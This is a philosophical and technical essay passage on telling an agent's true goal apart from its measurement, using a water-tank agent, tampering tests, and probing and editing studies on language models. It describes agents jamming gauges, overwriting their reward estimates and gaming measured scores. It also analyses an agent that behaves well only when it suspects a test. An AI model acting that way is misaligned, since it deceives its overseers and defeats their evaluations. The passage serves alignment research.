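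where R is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on the future. Suppose that the agent opens the valve and gets no reward yet, but its estimate of the level rises. It values its old situation at 5 and its new one at 10. With γ at 0.9, the sum is 0 + 9 − 5 = 4, so the action gets stronger. No reward has arrived, and the change comes from the agent's own rating of its new internal state. Later rewards will tend to correct bad ratings, but in the short run a high estimate did some of the selecting.

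The water level and the gauge reading are harder to separate because both caused the reward, the level by changing the reading. Neander's order of means and ends separates them, but gives an answer the designers wouldn't want. Just as toads benefited from prey and responded to light as a means of getting it, the tank agent was rewarded for the reading and raised the water as a means of raising it. By this test, the agent's behaviour has the function of raising the reading. The designers could reply that they chose the gauge because it indicates the water level, and Butlin does say that forms of learning have functions themselves, which for artificial systems come from design. If the design counts as part of the agent's history, the reading is again a means. It isn't obvious how far back the relevant history should go.

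Engineers can avoid some of this argument by training the agent in circumstances where the level and the reading come apart.

| What happens in training | Source of reward | What earns more | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The float always works | Gauge | Filling the tank | Level, gauge reading |
| The float sometimes jams at "full" for the rest of the run | Gauge | After a jam, nothing | Level, gauge reading |
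| The agent sometimes lifts the float, which is quicker than filling | Gauge | Lifting the float | Gauge reading |
| The float sometimes jams at "full" | Dipstick | Filling the tank even if the gauge reads "full" | Level, dipstick reading |

In the second row, the level and the reading differ, but training still can't favour either, because the float is jammed and the agent gets the reward whatever it does. Variation narrows the candidates only if the agent's reward depends on which of them it pursues. In the third row the reward does depend on this, but it favours the wrong candidate. The fourth row is the best for the designers, provided that the agent has some evidence of the level besides the float, such as a flow meter. To rule out the dipstick reading as well, training would have to include cases where the dipstick was wrong and the reward was still correct.

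### Whether a test reveals a goal or settles one

Suppose somebody trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using photographs in which every cat is black and every dog is white. The labels fit "cat or dog" and "black or white" equally well. If the classifier then calls a white cat a dog, it may seem to have been sorting by colour all along. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, retells a similar apocryphal story about a vision system for finding army tanks hidden in forests. All the training photographs with tanks came from sunny days, and all those without came from overcast ones.

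*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes two ways to generalize from a set of examples. Someone might be able to pick out all the dogs they have seen so far by asking "is it small and black?" They could apply that rule to everything else, which would count black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles. Or they could extend the word as people ordinarily do and arrive at the usual meaning of "dog". Both fit every example, so the examples can't establish that one of them was the meaning from the start.

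We have more to go on with a trained network, because its weights determine how it will respond to a white cat before anyone shows it one. A test therefore reveals a disposition the network already had. Whether it also reveals a goal depends on how the network produces the response. If the tank agent represents the level and the reading separately, and its choices follow one of them, then jamming the float reveals a goal it already had. But the agent may have a single quantity for both. Its reaction when the float and the flow meter disagree would then depend on how strongly each input happens to affect that quantity, which training had no reason to set one way or the other. Saying that such an agent had been pursuing the reading all along would be misleading. If the agent is still learning, the test can itself determine which one the agent pursues, because whatever earns more reward during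 the jam becomes more likely afterwards.

One rough check is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and see how each reacts to a jammed float. If their reactions differ, the shared training didn't determine the reaction, even though each network's weights did. If they all react alike, the data or the learning algorithm presumably favoured that reaction.

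People who think that an agent's past determines its goal would describe some of these cases differently. In the CoinRun experiments, agents trained to reach a coin ran past it to the end of the level once the coin had been moved. They failed if their goal was what earned reward in training, but succeeded if their goal was what their choices were organised to bring about, which was running to the right. The first description helps explain what went wrong, but the second is better for predicting what the agents will do next.

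Agents with different training histories can also behave identically. Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner perfectly, and he denies that the copy is an agent, because it never learned to choose outputs for their later effects. Two tank agents could have identical weights but different training, and they would work the valve identically from then on. An engineer about to install one of them would have no practical reason to care which it was, and the training record would be useful mainly as evidence about the weights.

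### Goals with nothing to refer to

The level and the reading both exist, but John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is about goals whose object may not exist. It concerns latent variables, which are quantities in a world model that an agent infers rather than observes directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables for us, since we receive only light, sound and other sensory input. Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on such variables, and on how things actually are rather than on our estimates. For example, you may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, not just to believe that they are, even if you will never find out.

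Latent variables belong to a model, and the model may be wrong. Suppose you want ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as success. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some latent variables clearly do correspond to something. For example, the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien with a very different model could recognise it, because examining one tree tells you about others.

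Someone who wants ghosts to be happy has a goal that nothing satisfies, because ghosts don't exist. This is different from a goal about their own model, since setting the model's ghost variable to "happy" wouldn't satisfy them. The example therefore doesn't support the view that goals are about internal states, even though only the variable exists.

Theories based on function have trouble with concepts of things that don't exist, such as ghosts and unicorns, because those things can't have helped to select anything. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that we build empty concepts out of simpler ones that do refer to something. That may work for unicorns, but a variable in a trained network needn't have simpler parts that refer to anything.

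A goal can also stop referring to a single object. Suppose the building has two tanks joined by a pipe, with the float in one and the pressure sensor in the other. The pipe keeps the levels equal throughout training, and the agent's model has a single variable for "the level". If somebody closes the pipe and one tank drains, the tanks no longer share a level. The agent's goal could then be about the level in the first tank, the second, both or the average, and nothing in its model or training distinguishes these possibilities.

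The opposite difficulty is that an internal state can correlate with too many things outside the agent. For example, we could list every state that a waterfall near the building was in when the agent's estimate was "full", then define a property that the waterfall has whenever it is in one of those states. The estimate matches this property perfectly over the recorded period, but only because we defined the property to fit the estimate. A less contrived example is a guard who checks a greenhouse for intruders. We could define an outside condition that holds when there is a visible intruder, a convincing mannequin or a gas that makes the guard hallucinate an intruder. The guard is never wrong about that condition, but is looking for intruders rather than for the condition.

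Armstrong's definition of a symbol requires only that an internal variable predict an outside one well, so it needs a limit on what can count as the outside variable. Without one, almost any state could represent almost anything. A sensible limit is that the outside variable's description should be reasonably simple and make sense without reference to the agent's internal states. This is close to Schulte's naturalness condition, and the need for such a limit gives that condition some defence against the charge of being ad hoc. But the limit excludes only contrived candidates. It allows both "the tank is at least 90% full" and "the gauge reads at least 90", since both are short descriptions that make sense without reference to an agent.

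## What perturbation tests can show about a trained system

Engineers can change something and watch the valve to test whether the agent's goal is "the tank is at least 90% full" or "the gauge reads at least 90", which they can't determine by comparing the two descriptions. They could break the float without telling the agent. They could offer the agent a way to alter its gauge or its own estimate, and make sure it knows what the alteration would do. Or they could edit the estimate directly inside the network.

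### What each goal predicts

Suppose that a competent agent understands its equipment, and that the float jams at "full" while the tank drains. If the float is the agent's only instrument, its estimate stays at "full" and it leaves the valve shut, whichever goal it has. The fault helps distinguish the goals if the agent also has a pressure sensor that it trusts more than the float, because its estimate then falls. An agent with the goal of high S still leaves the valve shut, since the float already reads "full". An agent with the goal of high W opens the valve, but so does an agent with the goal of high M if filling the tank is the only way it knows to raise its estimate.

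The engineers can also offer the agent a chance to tamper with the float or with its own estimate. As in the earlier comparison of plans for an empty tank, only the agent that wants a full reading (S) jams the float, and only the one that wants a high estimate (M) overwrites the estimate. The engineers need to make both offers, because an agent that declines one may still want what the other provides.

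Suppose the tank is empty and an engineer sets the estimate to 95 without warning. The agent that wants a full tank shuts the valve because it believes the tank is full, and the agent that wants a high estimate shuts it because the estimate is now high. The agent that wants a full reading also shuts it, because in the simple tank agent nothing reaches the valve except through M. Behaviour follows the edit under all three goals, so this test can't distinguish them. Similarly, a parent who is convinced that the children are already home will stop waiting at the school gate, but that doesn't mean the parent only ever wanted to believe they were home.

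The edit becomes informative if the agent knows about it in advance. Suppose the tank is full this evening, but the building will empty it by morning unless the agent refills it, which lowers the agent's payoff by 3. The engineers announce that they will freeze the estimate at "full" tonight. The agent can prevent this by locking its memory, which lowers its payoff by 1. Success in the morning adds 10, as before.

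- With the goal of high W, locking the memory and refilling the tank is worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. Permitting the edit is worth 0, because the agent will then leave the valve shut and the tank will run dry.
- With the goal of high S, the values are the same, because the float still works and will read "empty" in the morning.
- With the goal of high M, permitting the edit is worth 10 and preventing it is worth 6.

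The agent makes this choice while its beliefs are still accurate, so the choice depends on which future it prefers. After a surprise edit, its response depends on what it has come to believe.

| Change | High W | High S | High M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float jams at "full" over an empty tank; no other instrument | Valve shut | Valve shut | Valve shut |
| The same, with a trusted pressure sensor | Fills | Valve shut | Fills |
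| Agent can jam the float | Fills | Jams the float | Fills |
| Agent can overwrite its estimate | Fills | Fills | Overwrites |
| Surprise edit of the estimate to "full" | Valve shut | Valve shut | Valve shut |
| Announced edit that the agent can prevent | Prevents it | Prevents it | Permits it |

Surprise edits are more useful in an agent that stores separate numbers for the water level and the gauge reading. If the valve responds when an engineer changes one number but not the other, the agent's choices depend on the first. The engineer still has to find out which number represents the water level by changing the water and the gauge separately and seeing which number follows each. If a number robustly tracks the water, that is a reason to call it the water level.

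### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick put a version of the tampering offer to people. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a laboratory with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and that this shows we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. As with the tank agent's option of overwriting M, plugging in would satisfy you afterwards, but you have to decide beforehand.

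For *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard told participants that they were already in Nozick's experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard suggested that people who refuse to enter the machine may prefer the life they already have, rather than reality as such.

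Later studies have not settled the matter. Dan Weijers (2014) argued that reversed versions of the story introduce their own biases. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that most of their participants refused the machine, but that people were much more willing to take a pill with a similar effect, so some of the resistance is apparently to being attached to electrodes. It is also hard to infer a person's goals from a choice to stay in the machine, because someone might stay out of loyalty to friends who turn out to be simulated.

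The engineers could apply De Brigard's reversal to the rooftop tank by also offering to let the agent repair a float that has stuck at "full". An agent that wants a full tank over the long run should decline to jam a working float but be willing to give up a reasonable amount for the repair, since it can use a working gauge to see when to refill. An agent that wants a full reading should jam the working float and decline the repair. If an agent turns down both offers, it may just tend to leave its equipment alone, and its refusal to jam the float would then be weak evidence that it cares about water.

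### A causal definition of agents and their goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse can aim left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

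$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

so it aims right. If the experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it aims left. The rule by which a variable depends on its causes is that variable's mechanism, and here the mouse's policy responds to the mechanism that places the cheese. It also responds to the mechanism of the ice, since a mouse that slipped most of the time would aim the other way.

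To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from everything it affects and check whether the policy still responds to the variable's mechanism. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so it counts as the mouse's goal.

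Suppose the agent starts with an empty tank and makes one choice: it can push a lever left, which opens the inlet, or right, which does nothing. The gauge then takes a reading, which becomes the agent's estimate. The engineers tell the agent about every change in advance.

| Change | High W | High S | High M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the gauge from the water, then reverse the lever | Pushes the lever the other way | No reason to change | No reason to change |
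| Disconnect the estimate from the gauge, then make the gauge read "full" over an empty tank | Still fills | Leaves the tank empty | No reason to change |
| Make the estimate "full" when the gauge reads "empty" | Still fills | Still fills | Leaves the tank empty |

Each row isolates one variable by cutting off what comes after it, and identifies a different goal. So an experimenter could in principle separate W, S and M even though they lie on a single causal chain.

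The definition requires the agent to know about the change and to be able to respond. A trained network whose weights no longer change usually can't, so Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy is generally not an agent by their definition, whereas the training process that produced it is. If the tank's engineers reversed the gauge and trained a new network, it would learn to keep the tank empty, because the reward comes from the gauge. The test therefore identifies the gauge reading as the training process's goal, regardless of what any particular network pursues. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin changed what the agents learned only if it was moved during training. An agent that can read a notice about the gauge and change its plans needs no retraining, so an experimenter can test it directly.

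The answer can also depend on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which an actor picks actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the two are modelled separately, the actor's goal is a high score from the critic, which is a number inside the system, and the critic's goal is to match the actual reward. If they are modelled as a single agent, that agent has an incentive to influence both the outside world and the reward. A tank agent of this design would contain a part whose goal was about an internal number, but that would not describe the whole agent well.

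The test's result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose an engineer's model contains the lever and the water level but not the gauge. An agent that wants the gauge to read full will still reverse its lever when the engineer reverses the lever's effect on the water. Because the model has no gauge to disconnect, the test identifies the water level as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a goal depends on the choice of variables.

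*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more technical objection that the definition doesn't specify what makes something a mechanism. A modeller can write the same causal model with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical. The correctness proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best policy, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. A tank agent that is only fairly good at its job violates the first assumption.

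### A map inside a language model

Every prediction so far has assumed that we know what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues tried to find out what GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated their grids, believed. They recorded some of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, just before it began to reason about its next move. Then they trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was in each cell of the grid from those activations.

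The non-linear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, while the linear probe, which could only take weighted sums of activations, identified 39.1%. The non-linear probe usually marked the goal's true cell as the goal, but it also marked neighbouring cells. Its single best guess for the position of the model or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the 57.9% figure needs a baseline, because on an open grid as many as two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to the goal, so even a random move is often optimal. The figure was 88.4% on fairly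 open grids and 37.4% on the most maze-like ones, where usually only one direction is right. The real grid also generally predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, perhaps because the comparison reduced each blurry location to a single cell.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about belief, and it shows how an agent can fail at a task while still acting sensibly on what it believes. It doesn't answer the question raised by the tank example, because the model always received the complete grid as text. Arghal and colleagues chose this to avoid complications with memory and uncertainty, but it means the text never differed from the grid in the way a gauge reading can differ from the actual water level. So we can't tell from these runs whether the model's goal was for its marker to be on the goal square or for the text to show it there.

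One of the perturbations Arghal and colleagues tried does bear on goals: they added a key to some grids that had no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. A test with only a goal square and walls would not have revealed this tendency to collect keys.

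### Editing what an agent believes

Researchers can sometimes decode a belief from a model without being able to change it. Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing activations from one run with those from a run on a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the text that depicted the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect.

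In a follow-up with the same language model, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across 3,194 decisions on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They could predict fairly well from one group of activations how settled the model was on its next move. But when they pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction. Even replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

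Editing the written reasoning worked much better. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. Above 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time, while a neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases. These edits targeted the choice of move rather than the model's representation of the grid, so they are not quite the edit of M the engineers have in mind. But they show that an experimenter can accurately read something from a network at a place where changing it has very little effect.

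Other experiments have had more success. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict moves in Othello and found an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The experimenters used a probe to find how the agent represented its plans, then edited its internal state to encode worse plans, which the agent carried out.

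None of these results would settle which goal the tank agent has. If an edit of M has no effect on the valve, the engineers may have missed another copy of the estimate. If the valve follows the edit, an agent with any of the three goals would have behaved that way. The Othello network's predictions depend on its internal board, but nobody would infer from this that the network's goal is for that board to look a certain way.

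### Separating the outcome from the measurement

To give an agent a chance to tamper, an experimenter has to put the measuring equipment within its reach. In most simulated environments, the reward comes from code that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (2020) introduced a platform where all feedback passes through objects in the simulated world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes tasks that store each value as the distance between two blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the agent's feedback for the next step, while pushing the other corrupts all later feedback. Tampering follows from the ordinary physics of the simulation, so nobody has to program a special action for it. *REALab* acknowledges that the range of possible tampering is small compared with the real world, and that agents have less occasion to touch the blocks than they would have to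 interact with human supervisors.

Later work looked at how an outsider could detect tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The task is to determine whether the outcome was real when every measurement is positive. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that when agents modify their own software, tampering can carry over from one version to the next and accumulate.

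*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows in a small experiment why the experimenter needs a separate record of the outcome. An agent could clean up dirt properly or use a "cover" action that raised its measured score. After 500 episodes of training on the measured score alone, it reached 23 on that score and 0 out of a possible 4 on the true one. A second agent, whose training also included a constraint against the exploit, had the same measured score but a true score of 2, and never used the cover action. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, so the constraint may not account for all of the difference. *OPERA* (2026) applies the same idea to physical optics experiments run by language-model agents, and counts improvements in the score that don't show up when results are compared with a reference hidden from the agent.

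In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents something close to the option of overwriting M. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It was rewarded for finishing and for each fall in three "needs", numbers between 0 and 1 that could build up over time. The needs fell when the agent saw a new view, picked something up or opened a door. In some training runs, an otherwise useless action reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they learned in all 20 runs without the action and in none with it.

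It would be natural to conclude that these agents had come to prefer satisfaction to the task, but the reward gave them no reason to. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three needs, each of which starts at 0.5. A step earns the amount by which D falls, so over T steps everything cancels except the first and last values:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le D_0=3\times 0.5^2=0.75$$

An agent that never finishes the task can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it uses the reset. By using the reset once or twice and also finishing, it could have earned at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked per task.

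The agents' behaviour was close to random. In two of the four main settings, they used the reset less often than an agent choosing actions at random would have. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, rather than learning to tamper. When each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents in all 20 runs learned the task, although in 7 of those runs they still used the reset at least once per episode on average. An experimenter who looked only at whether the agents finished could easily have concluded that they had the equivalent of a goal of high M.

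All of these agents could tamper while they were still learning, so the experiments show what training produces when tampering is available, not what an agent trained with an accurate gauge wants. To learn the latter for the tank, the engineers would have to finish training the agent, then offer it the chance to tamper and explain the offer.

### Limits of the tests

Engineers can only try a finite number of perturbations. Suppose the agent turns down 100 different tampering offers, chosen at random from some range. The engineers can then be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 3% of offers from that range, since

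$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$$

But the calculation gives no information about offers outside the range. If every test involved the float, the agent's attitude to rewiring the sensor is still unknown. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a related problem with rewards, in which good performance without a reset action did not predict performance with one. A computer search selected a reward by how well it helped agents learn two tasks, neither of which let them reset their needs. In one of the tasks, agents trained with the selected reward had an average success rate of 0.829 during training. When new agents trained with the same reward and could also reset their needs for free, the average was 0.136.

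Incompetence can also look like indifference, as it did with the near-random agents. Okcu and colleagues report three cases in which the language model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. If the tank agent correctly reports that the tank is empty but leaves the valve shut, it may not care about water, or it may be bad at acting on what it knows. The engineers could check whether the agent reliably fills the tank when the gauge works and tampering is impossible. Incompetence can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent with the goal of a high reading will fill the tank if it hasn't worked out that lifting the float is easier. Before crediting an agent for turning down an offer, the engineers should check that it would use the same lever correctly for a harmless purpose.

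An agent that recognises a test is a harder problem. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals might behave well when that serves its purposes. Take an agent with the goal of a high reading that cares about future runs as well as the present one. Jamming the float earns it 9 per run and filling the tank earns 7, as in the earlier comparison. It expects N more runs. If it jams the float during a test, the engineers will shut it down and it will earn nothing more. If it jams the float outside a test, nobody will notice. With a probability p that the present run is a test, and no tests to come, the agent compares

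$$\text{jam now: } 9+(1-p)\,9N \qquad\qquad \text{fill now: } 7+9N$$

Jamming now is better only if p is less than 2/(9N). With ten runs to come, the agent will fill the tank if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that this is a test. It will then behave like an agent that wants a full tank.

Tests are informative only when the agent knows it can tamper, but a clearly labelled lever that jams the float, with a note explaining what it does, is the sort of thing that would make a capable agent suspicious. Hiding the lever doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that never notices it will fill the tank whichever of the three goals it has.

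## Whether the question is empirical, verbal or a matter of degree

Even if the engineers learned how the tank agent would respond to every fault and every chance to tamper, they might still disagree about its goal. One might insist that its goal is a full tank and another that its goal is a full reading, while a third might say that the other two are only arguing about words.

Psychologists have similar disputes, for example about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely keep track of how people behave. The philosopher Nicholas Shea notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that such disputes are often about more than what the infants respond to and what they do.

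### Content as something to discover

Shea thinks causal facts settle these disputes. He starts with outcomes that a system produces because a process such as learning or natural selection has stabilised the behaviour that leads to them. An internal state correlates with many outside conditions. On his account, it represents, roughly, the condition that directly explains why the behaviour succeeded and so became stable.

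In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea gives the example of a rat in a maze. The rat is at a location L, sets off in the right direction and finds food, which reinforces what it did. A cell in its brain was firing at the time, and this firing correlates with being at L, but also with a little black dot on the floor there and with a particular arrangement of visible landmarks. The rat got the food because it started from L. The dot could explain its success only with the extra information that the dot makes it likely the rat is at L. So the cell represents the location, not the dot. Similarly, an object tips the scales because of its mass, even though its volume may correlate with its mass.

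For the tank agent, the same test seems to favour the gauge reading, as Neander's order of means and ends did, because the tank's level explains the reward only if we add that a full tank makes the gauge read "full". If the engineers had based the reward on something else, the answer would have been different, but it still wouldn't depend on anyone's reasons for asking.

The account can also favour the more useful of two candidates for what an animal represents. Shea describes a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the sight and smell of the plants. Spawning in a pool outside a plant wouldn't be a failure, so Shea concludes that the frog represents the location of water rather than of pitcher plants. On this account, what an animal represents depends on what its behaviour needs to succeed, even if the animal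 detects it by way of something else.

Shea accepts that some ambiguity remains. When a frog snaps at a fly, there may be no fact about whether it represents a flying insect or a flying nutritious object, because the frog is too simple a system to support the distinction. More complicated systems leave less room for ambiguity because the interpretations of their parts have to fit together. If the tank agent compares an estimate with a target, for example, taking the estimate to be about the level and the target to be about the reading would poorly explain why the valve opens when it does. This rules out mixed interpretations, but the estimate and target could still both be about the level or both be about the reading.

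Shea designed the account for simple representations and set beliefs and desires aside, so it may not extend to an agent that can change its plans after reading a notice about its gauge.

Even if we knew what every state in the network represented, we might not know what goal the agent as a whole was pursuing. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea compares two ways of deciding whether an AI system is an agent. Behaviour-based accounts require a pattern of behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of some goal. This already involves some coherence, because a system that keeps undoing its own work doesn't show such a pattern. Realist accounts require actual internal representations of goals. A system could have several of these and still act at cross purposes, so a realist has to add coherence as a further requirement.

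Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' respect. They need a fairly stable way to trade one goal off against the other, or they will advance each at the other's expense. A tank agent could have the same problem if one component favoured plans with a high predicted level and another favoured plans with a high predicted reading. It might wedge a brick under the float in the morning and remove it in the afternoon to get an accurate gauge. An engineer could identify what both components represent and still have no good answer to what the agent wants. Finding out whether anything in the network settles the conflict would take further empirical work.

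### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan agrees that there are real internal states with real causes and effects, but denies that these facts give any of the states a single correct content. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she makes three claims:

1. Calling an internal state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about.
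2. Content isn't essential to the state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People attribute content for a purpose. It is a "gloss", an informal description that suits what they are trying to explain.

Egan uses a device that adds to illustrate the part she takes to be real. We can match its physical states to numbers so that whenever two states stand for two numbers, the state they produce stands for the sum. This mapping describes how the device works, and there is little point in asking whether its states *really* represent numbers. A full theory of a visual system would likewise describe the calculations it performs and how its states correlate with things in the animal's surroundings. According to Egan, that is enough to explain why the animal succeeds, without treating the correlations as content.

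When a frog catches a fly, its internal state correlates with flies, with food, and with small dark moving things. Egan would let the theorist choose which of these to describe the state as representing, depending on what the theorist wants to explain. "Fly" is suitable for explaining the frog's role in its environment, "food" for explaining how the process helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" for explaining how the mechanism works.

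On this view, an engineer repairing the valve circuit might call M an estimate of the reading, while a caretaker who wants to know why the taps ran dry might call it an estimate of the water level. Neither has missed a fact that the other has found. But the agent made a mistake when the float jammed by the caretaker's gloss, and none by the engineer's. Egan thinks one of the main uses of content is to let us sort a system's performances into accurate ones and errors.

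In her review of Shea's book, Egan argued that his account also depends on a choice of this kind. An animal's states have many causal relations to its surroundings, and she thinks favouring the direct explanations over the indirect ones reflects what the theorist finds useful. Shea replies that his rule picks out causes, and that whether something is a cause doesn't depend on the observer. He compares this to the length of a text. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but we measure their length by counting words.

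Once we accept Shea's rule, its verdicts don't depend on our interests. This is convincing for the frog, since being black never helped anything feed a frog. The tank is harder because the level and the reading are both causes of the reward, and a rule that favours the one closer to it needs a reason. Shea's reason is that content should explain success, and we can't tell from correlations alone which of a system's reliable outcomes count as successes.

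Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise another objection to Egan's view. She is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that represent, but they argue that neuroscientists can't find the vehicles without assigning content first. An experimenter looks for activity that correlates with something like the onset of a cue, provisionally treats the activity as representing it, and then revises both the content and the vehicle. The vehicle might at first be a cell's firing rate, and later the timing of its signals or the activity of a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan's position is unstable, because if content is only a gloss, the vehicles should be too.

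Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the cue is one of the objective facts that help to determine content, not the content itself, and that its relation to the neural activity belongs in the theory. A provisional label can help a scientist discover a state without being essential to it. For her, the crucial question is whether such facts determine content completely or only together with the theorist's goals, and she complains that Mace and Roskies never address it.

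Egan's argument seems stronger, at least for trained networks. Suppose an engineer finds M by training a probe to predict the water level from the network's activity. Using the readings as labels would have given the same numbers, because the level and the reading always agreed. The choice of label helped the engineer find M, but it doesn't show whether M represents the level or the reading.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, discusses a case in which content seems to matter more. Chang and Tsao studied cells in macaque brains that respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Every cell appears to do the same calculation, a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, but some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Since the mathematical function is the same, Heemskerk argues, Chang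 and Tsao must be distinguishing the cells by what they represent.

Heemskerk considers the objection that cells with different weights compute different functions. He replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which describe how each cell responds to features of actual faces. Without those features, we would learn little from the weights about how the animal recognises anyone. Egan could probably accept this, because her theory already includes correlations with the outside world, though she does not call them content. Heemskerk also concedes a good deal to her, since he counts "shape", as Chang and Tsao technically define it, as real content but thinks talk of the cells representing *faces* is merely a gloss.

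The more useful part of Heemskerk's paper for the tank is its restriction on what can count as content. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to neurons that can't register more than 50. An experimenter could tell the colours apart from this neuron, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so the difference shouldn't count as part of what the neuron represents for the brain. Similarly, engineers might decode from a network that the float and the pressure sensor disagree, and mistakenly count this as content for the network although nothing that works the valve uses it. But the restriction can't separate the level from the reading in training, because the valve circuit could decode the same information about both.

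Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that ambiguity supports Egan's conclusion at all. If we can't specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that the answer depends entirely on our interests. Some answers are wrong, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. Likewise, the tank agent's estimate may be ambiguous between the level and the reading, but it isn't about the temperature of the building next door. Egan could agree, since she has the theorist choose among conditions that actually correlate with the state, so the dispute is only over which of those fairly few conditions the state represents and what settles the choice.

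### The case against measuring goals

Egan's argument is about content in general. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is, only how well it fits the model someone is using to describe it.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with measures based on behaviour, especially the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which scores a system by how well we can predict its choices if we assume that it is maximising a given utility. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as doing everything possible to get cheese. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. The measure gives a score of zero for any goal that the system can't affect. But they point out that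 zero is also the highest score available in the grid without cheese, so every way of behaving there counts as equally directed at cheese.

These are good examples of uninformative tests, but they hardly show that there is no fact about what the mouse wants. Someone could test that by putting cheese in the grid and seeing where the mouse goes. The tank agent's training was uninformative in much the same way, and jamming the float remedied that.

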